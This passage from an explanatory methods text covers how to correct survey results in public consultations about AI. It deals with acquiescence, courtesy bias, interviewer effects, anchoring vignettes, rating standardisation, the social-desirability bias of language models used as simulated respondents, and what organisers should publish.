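agree with its opposite = a + (1 − a) × (1 − p)

Adding the two lines cancels *p* and leaves 1 + a. Here the total is 1.16, so 16% of people would agree with anything. The first line then gives

p = (0.64 − 0.16) ÷ 0.84 = 0.57

Support is therefore 57% among people who responded to the statement's content. With 500 people in each half, the margin of error is about 4 points.

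The correction matters most when groups differ in acquiescence. If 64% of another village also agreed with the rule but only 36% agreed with its opposite, the total would be 100%, so the correction would leave its support at 64%. The two villages would have given the same answer to the original question but would seem to hold different views. *Survey Response Styles Across Cultures* warns that response styles can create such false similarities.

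However, the 57% leaves out the people who agree with anything. Applying it to the whole village assumes that they would divide the same way as their neighbours if they considered the question. Without that assumption, we know only that 48% of villagers support the rule (57% of 84%), 36% oppose it, and 16% could privately hold either view. Private support could be anywhere from 48% to 64%, so the rule may not have a majority.

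Some people also disagree with everything, and in the total they cancel out some of those who agree with everything. If 26% always agreed and 10% always disagreed, the total would still be 1.16, but 36% of villagers would have unknown views instead of 16%. Putting both statements to the same people would reveal both habits, though some would notice the trick and try to be consistent.

The statements must also be true opposites. A villager who wants the assistant to suggest another talk with the elder could honestly reject both "it should tell her" and "it should keep quiet". The calculation would count her as disagreeing out of habit, and so underestimate how many people agree out of habit.

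Courtesy is a more serious problem because the correction can fail to remove it. Suppose villagers can tell that the visitor likes the rule, and politeness adds 10 points to agreement with it and takes 10 points from agreement with its opposite. Without politeness, the two figures would have been 54% and 62%. These also add up to 1.16, so the estimate of acquiescence is the same, but the corrected support is 45%. A team that corrected for acquiescence would still report a 57% majority for a rule that most people privately oppose.

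### When interviewers make answers alike

People who talk to the same interviewer tend to give similar answers, perhaps because she smiles at certain replies or reads a question in a leading tone. The intraclass correlation (ρ), used in survey guidelines from the University of Michigan, measures this as the share of the total variation in answers that comes from differences between interviewers. It is 0 if who asks makes no difference, and 1 if each interviewer hears the same answer from everyone she interviews.

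Similar answers carry less information than independent ones. The design effect is the number of times larger this makes the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of interviews each interviewer does. If 20 interviewers do 50 interviews each and ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45. Estimates from their 1,000 interviews are then about as precise as estimates from 290 independent ones, and the margin of error for a question with evenly split answers grows from about 3 percentage points to nearly 6.

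Doing more interviews with the same staff hardly helps. If those 20 people did 100 interviews each, the 2,000 interviews would be worth about 336 independent ones. Dividing the original 1,000 among 100 interviewers would make them worth about 690. If a small team used four interviewers to collect 100 spoken answers and compared them with 300 private ballots, a ρ of 0.05 for the spoken answers would raise the margin of error on the gap from 11 points to about 16.

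Interviewers affect the answers to some questions much more. Di Maio and Fiala's figure for political questions in Uganda implies a ρ of about 0.3. At that level, if each interviewer did 50 interviews, 1,000 interviews would be only about as precise as 64 independent ones.

Before applying the formula, researchers have to separate the effect of the interviewer from the effect of the area. Schnell and Kreuter (2005), in *Separating Interviewer and Sampling-Point Effects*, did this in a national survey about fear of crime by using more than one interviewer in each area. For most questions, the interviewer made answers more alike than the neighbourhood did, even though people who live on the same streets might be expected to give similar answers about crime.

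If each interviewer had worked in only one area, the effect of a dangerous neighbourhood on people's answers could have been mistaken for the effect of an interviewer who alarmed them. *The anchoring method* offers a statistical adjustment for surveys that didn't assign interviewers at random, and warns that without it managers may blame good interviewers for the features of their areas. Ignoring interviewer effects altogether makes results look more precise than they are.

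Allowing for interviewer differences gives a more realistic margin of error, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the interviewers share. Suppose 50% of people privately approve of a rule, but every interviewer wears the company's badge and this raises approval to 70%. An analysis of 1,000 interviews that ignored interviewer differences would give a range of 67% to 73%. Allowing for them with a design effect of 3.45 would widen the range to 65% to 75%, which is still far above 50%.

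When one interviewer questions everybody, as an AI interviewer can, and the correlation between answers given to the same interviewer (ρ) is 0.05, no number of interviews gives more information than 20 independent ones about what people would tell interviewers in general. This limit applies to AI interviewers only if answers vary as much between models as they do between human interviewers, which a consultation that uses one model can't test.

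### Fixed points on a scale

People can also use the same scale differently without anyone influencing them. Amartya Sen pointed out that people in Kerala live longer than people elsewhere in India but report the most illness, while people in Bihar live shorter lives and report the least. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, use this example to introduce anchoring vignettes. These are short descriptions of invented people, whom respondents rate on the same scale they use for themselves. Everyone rates the same descriptions, so differences in the ratings can show differences in how people use the scale.

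The method could be adapted to questions about AI. For example, the farmer and a student in the city could each rate their own assistant's reliability from 1 to 5, then rate two assistants described to them.

| What they rate | Farmer | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Own assistant | 4 | 3 |
| An assistant that names the wrong pest half the time | 3 | 1 |
| An assistant that names the wrong pest once in 20 times | 5 | 3 |
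| Own assistant's corrected position | 3 | 4 |

The corrected position is 1 if a respondent rates their own assistant below the worse of the two described assistants, 2 if they rate it equal to the worse one, 3 if between the two, 4 if equal to the better one, and 5 if above both. The farmer gave the higher rating, but the student seems to have the more reliable assistant. If a respondent gives all three assistants a 5, the corrected position could be 2, 3 or 4, so the method gives a range instead of a single number.

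King and colleagues asked people in parts of China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in a free election, and nothing similar had happened in China. Even so, the 430 Chinese respondents reported more say than the 551 Mexicans.

The respondents also rated five invented people who lacked clean water. One of them, Moses, couldn't vote, thought nobody in the government cared, and suffered in silence. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say in government lower than his. Correcting the answers with these ratings showed the Mexicans having more say than the Chinese. No perfect measure existed to check this against, but the corrected order fits what was known about the two political systems much better than the uncorrected one.

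The correction depends on two assumptions. Response consistency means people use the scale the same way for themselves as for the descriptions. Vignette equivalence means everyone understands each description the same way, apart from random error. Equivalence would fail if the farmer took "the wrong pest" to mean a ruined harvest while the student took it to mean a mistake in an essay.

Tests of these assumptions have mostly involved health, and the results are discouraging. *Slipping Anchor?* (Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and O'Donnell, 2011) tested both assumptions among older people in England and rejected them for physical and mental functioning, although a less demanding test didn't reject response consistency for mental functioning.

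Hirve, Gómez-Olivé and colleagues (2013), in *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults*, tested the method on people aged 50 and over at eight sites in Africa and Asia. Respondents rated the difficulty in moving around in one description at an average of 4.12 out of 5 in Bangladesh and 3.33 in Indonesia. The correction would treat this gap as a difference in how people use the scale, but respondents in the two countries could also have pictured different conditions.

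Hirve and colleagues found that vignette equivalence held within some countries but not between countries. They could test response consistency at only three sites, where researchers had also measured abilities such as walking speed, grip strength and memory for words. They concluded that they couldn't use the vignettes to correct comparisons across these countries, the kind of correction a global consultation about AI would want to make.

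Better vignettes may help. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022) say in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes* that the assumptions often fail. They tested pictures as an alternative to text, and pictures could suit villagers who can't read. But the two assumptions partly conflict. *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, which describes a study of patients' quality of life, explains that detailed descriptions help everyone imagine the same case but make it harder to identify with the person described.

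Vignettes also don't remove courtesy towards the visitor. The farmer has no reason to flatter an invented assistant, so if she politely adds a point to her rating of the visitor's assistant, that point remains after the correction. Such courtesy violates response consistency, and it is the distortion that people running a consultation would most want to remove.

A test of response consistency might reveal courtesy bias. Kapteyn, Smith and colleagues, in *Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency*, asked people to describe and rate their own health, then later showed them vignettes that were really descriptions of themselves. An AI team could ask a farmer what her assistant got right and wrong, then a month later have her rate the same record, described as that of a stranger's assistant. If villagers consistently rated the stranger's assistant lower, courtesy would be a likely reason, although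 some of them would probably recognise their own stories.

Anchoring vignettes suit questions about amounts, such as how reliable an assistant is or how much say people have over AI, but they are much harder to write for values. A respectful assistant might keep quiet about an elder's mistake in one village and mention it gently in another. King and colleagues accept that no correction can make answers comparable if the idea means something different in each place.

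### What standardising throws away

Preference datasets have a simpler option, which is to measure each rating against the person's other ratings:

standardised rating = (rating − the person's average) ÷ the spread of the person's ratings

Standardising each person's ratings removes a habit of rating everything highly, but it also removes any real opinion that affects all of that person's ratings. Suppose a woman rates four replies about grief 90, 80, 85 and 85, while a religious man rates the same replies 30, 20, 25 and 25 because none of them mentions God. Their standardised ratings are identical. A developer would learn that they ranked the replies the same way, but not that he found all four unacceptable.

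Dividing each person's ratings by their spread can erase how strongly people feel. Someone who rates three replies 49, 50 and 51 hardly cares which one the assistant gives, whereas someone who rates them 0, 50 and 100 cares a lot. After standardising, the two sets of ratings are identical. If the lowest-rated reply gave dangerous medical advice, this would discard the most useful information in the second person's ratings, which is how strongly they objected to that reply.

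Standardising by country has a similar drawback. It gives every country the same average, so the corrected data can't show whether Kenyans like AI more than Italians do, although they can still show which replies each group prefers. Researchers sometimes check each question for bias by comparing it with the average of several others on the same subject. King and colleagues object that this assumes the other questions are unbiased on average, even though each of them is also being checked for bias.

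A safer approach is to have everyone rate the same few replies, including an obviously bad one, and to publish the original ratings beside the standardised ones. A participant who gives the bad reply 80 probably rates generously, while one who gives it 5 and everything else 25 may actually dislike what the models offered. People can still interpret the shared replies differently, as they do vignettes.

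### Why a language model is a poor baseline

Language models, like people, tend to give socially desirable answers. When there are no private answers to compare with, researchers therefore can't reliably measure bias by comparing villagers' answers with those of a model simulating them.

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024), Salecha, Ireland and colleagues gave a standard personality questionnaire to several models in 2023. When GPT-4 saw 20 questions at once instead of one, its scores became more flattering by an average of 1.2 standard deviations of human scores. Several of the models could recognise a personality test from five questions. Rewording the questions to mean the opposite cut the shift by roughly half, so acquiescence (the tendency to agree with statements) can't explain all of it.

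In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (December 2025) used three models to imitate 5,441 respondents to a 2020 US election survey. They gave each simulated person eight characteristics, such as age, race, party and church attendance, and asked ten questions on subjects including refugees, gay marriage and gun control. The smallest model often gave the same socially approved answer for nearly everyone. GPT-4.1-mini did the same on racial diversity and drug addiction, where the real respondents disagreed much more.

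Neutral wording that asked what "this respondent" would think brought GPT-4.1-mini closer to the real answers on six of the ten questions and the smallest model closer on nine. The third model improved significantly on only two. Telling the models there were no correct answers and asking them to be sincere often moved their answers further from the real ones. On a measure where 0 means two sets of answers match perfectly, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.10 with the original questions, 0.08 with the neutral wording and 0.15 with the appeal to sincerity.

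Social desirability may not explain all of these errors. Chapala and colleagues acknowledge that a model may give a safe answer because it has too little information about a group. They also drew each characteristic independently, which would have produced some odd combinations of party and ideology. All three models are now well behind the best ones, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems.

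A better model wouldn't solve the underlying problem, because researchers usually test a simulation by checking whether it matches people's survey answers. If people gave those answers out of politeness, even a perfect simulation would reproduce the distortion. The farmer's reported answer would then match the model's, and a researcher could mistake the agreement for proof that she was frank.

Language models also struggle with some answer formats. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) couldn't get meaningful spreads of answers on ten-point scales, so it reduced those questions to positive or negative. Model ratings may still help organisers decide where they need more people. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), human raters agreed with one another more when AI ratings clearly separated two replies, but that agreement doesn't show whether they answered out of courtesy. Chapala and colleagues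 ask researchers to label simulated answers wherever they appear, which would at least stop readers from mistaking them for a village's opinion.

### What organisers should publish

Outsiders can check for distortion only if the organisers publish how they obtained each answer.

| What to publish | What it allows others to do |
|---|---|
| A code for each interviewer, and how the team assigned them | Estimate ρ and correct the margin of error |
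| An AI interviewer's model version, instructions and follow-up questions | Look for praise and hints, or repeat the interview |
| The sponsor, and the introduction each person received | Compare answers under different introductions |
| Exact wording in every language, including reversed statements | Estimate acquiescence and check translations |
| The order of questions and options for each person | Measure order effects |
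| Language and mode, such as a ballot, phone call or web form | Avoid mistaking a difference in method for one in values |
| Raw votes and ratings, including passes and skipped questions | Recalculate results under other assumptions |

Large surveys routinely do much of this. *What Types of Survey Questions are Prone to Interviewer Effects?* (2025) draws on 29,000 correlations within interviewers from 28 countries in the European Social Survey, which can be calculated only if there is a record of who interviewed whom. That survey also uses results from earlier rounds to predict its design effects, according to *Considering interviewer and design effects when planning sample sizes*. The organisers of a second AI consultation could do the same if the first published its interviewer codes.

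Collective constitutions should also list, for each principle, the statements it came from, any changes moderators made, and how many people in each group agreed, disagreed or passed. Readers could then work out which principles would have missed the cutoff if agreement had been five points lower.

If everything is published, an interviewer's code and a respondent's age and language might be enough to identify her in a small village. Organisers could remove some personal details from the public file and let approved researchers use the full one under supervision. They should explain these limits before asking any questions, so that people don't hold back.

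### Reporting a range

A single corrected figure doesn't show the assumptions behind it, but a range can show how the result changes as a team allows for more sources of error. The table compares the rule about elders with a second rule, that the assistant should say when it is unsure. For the second rule, 94% agreed with the statement and 14% with its opposite. For each rule, 500 people heard each version, 20 interviewers split the interviews for both versions evenly, and ρ is 0.05.

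| What the team allows for | Support for correcting elders | Support for admitting doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64% | 94% |
| Acquiescence, if people who agree with anything privately think like the rest | 57% | 93% |
| Acquiescence, whatever those people privately think | 48% to 64% | 86% to 94% |
| Chance and interviewer differences as well | 42% to 70% | 81% to 97% |
| Up to 10 points of courtesy as well | 32% to 70% | 71% to 97% |

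The ranges in the last three rows assume that nobody disagrees out of habit. In the fourth row, the team widens the range at both ends by the usual margin of error, based on the 25 people who answered each version for each interviewer. Allowing for courtesy lowers only the bottom of the range, because the visitor seemed to favour both rules. If some villagers might have been trying to please an elder who disliked the rules, the team should raise the top as well.

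The 10 points have to come from evidence, such as a comparison with private ballots or an experiment that gives people opposite hints about what the organisers want. A team without such evidence could report how large the courtesy effect would have to be to change the decision. The range for correcting elders extends below 50% even before any allowance for courtesy, so the project shouldn't claim that most people support that rule. The rule about admitting doubt would keep its majority unless courtesy had added more than about 31 points.
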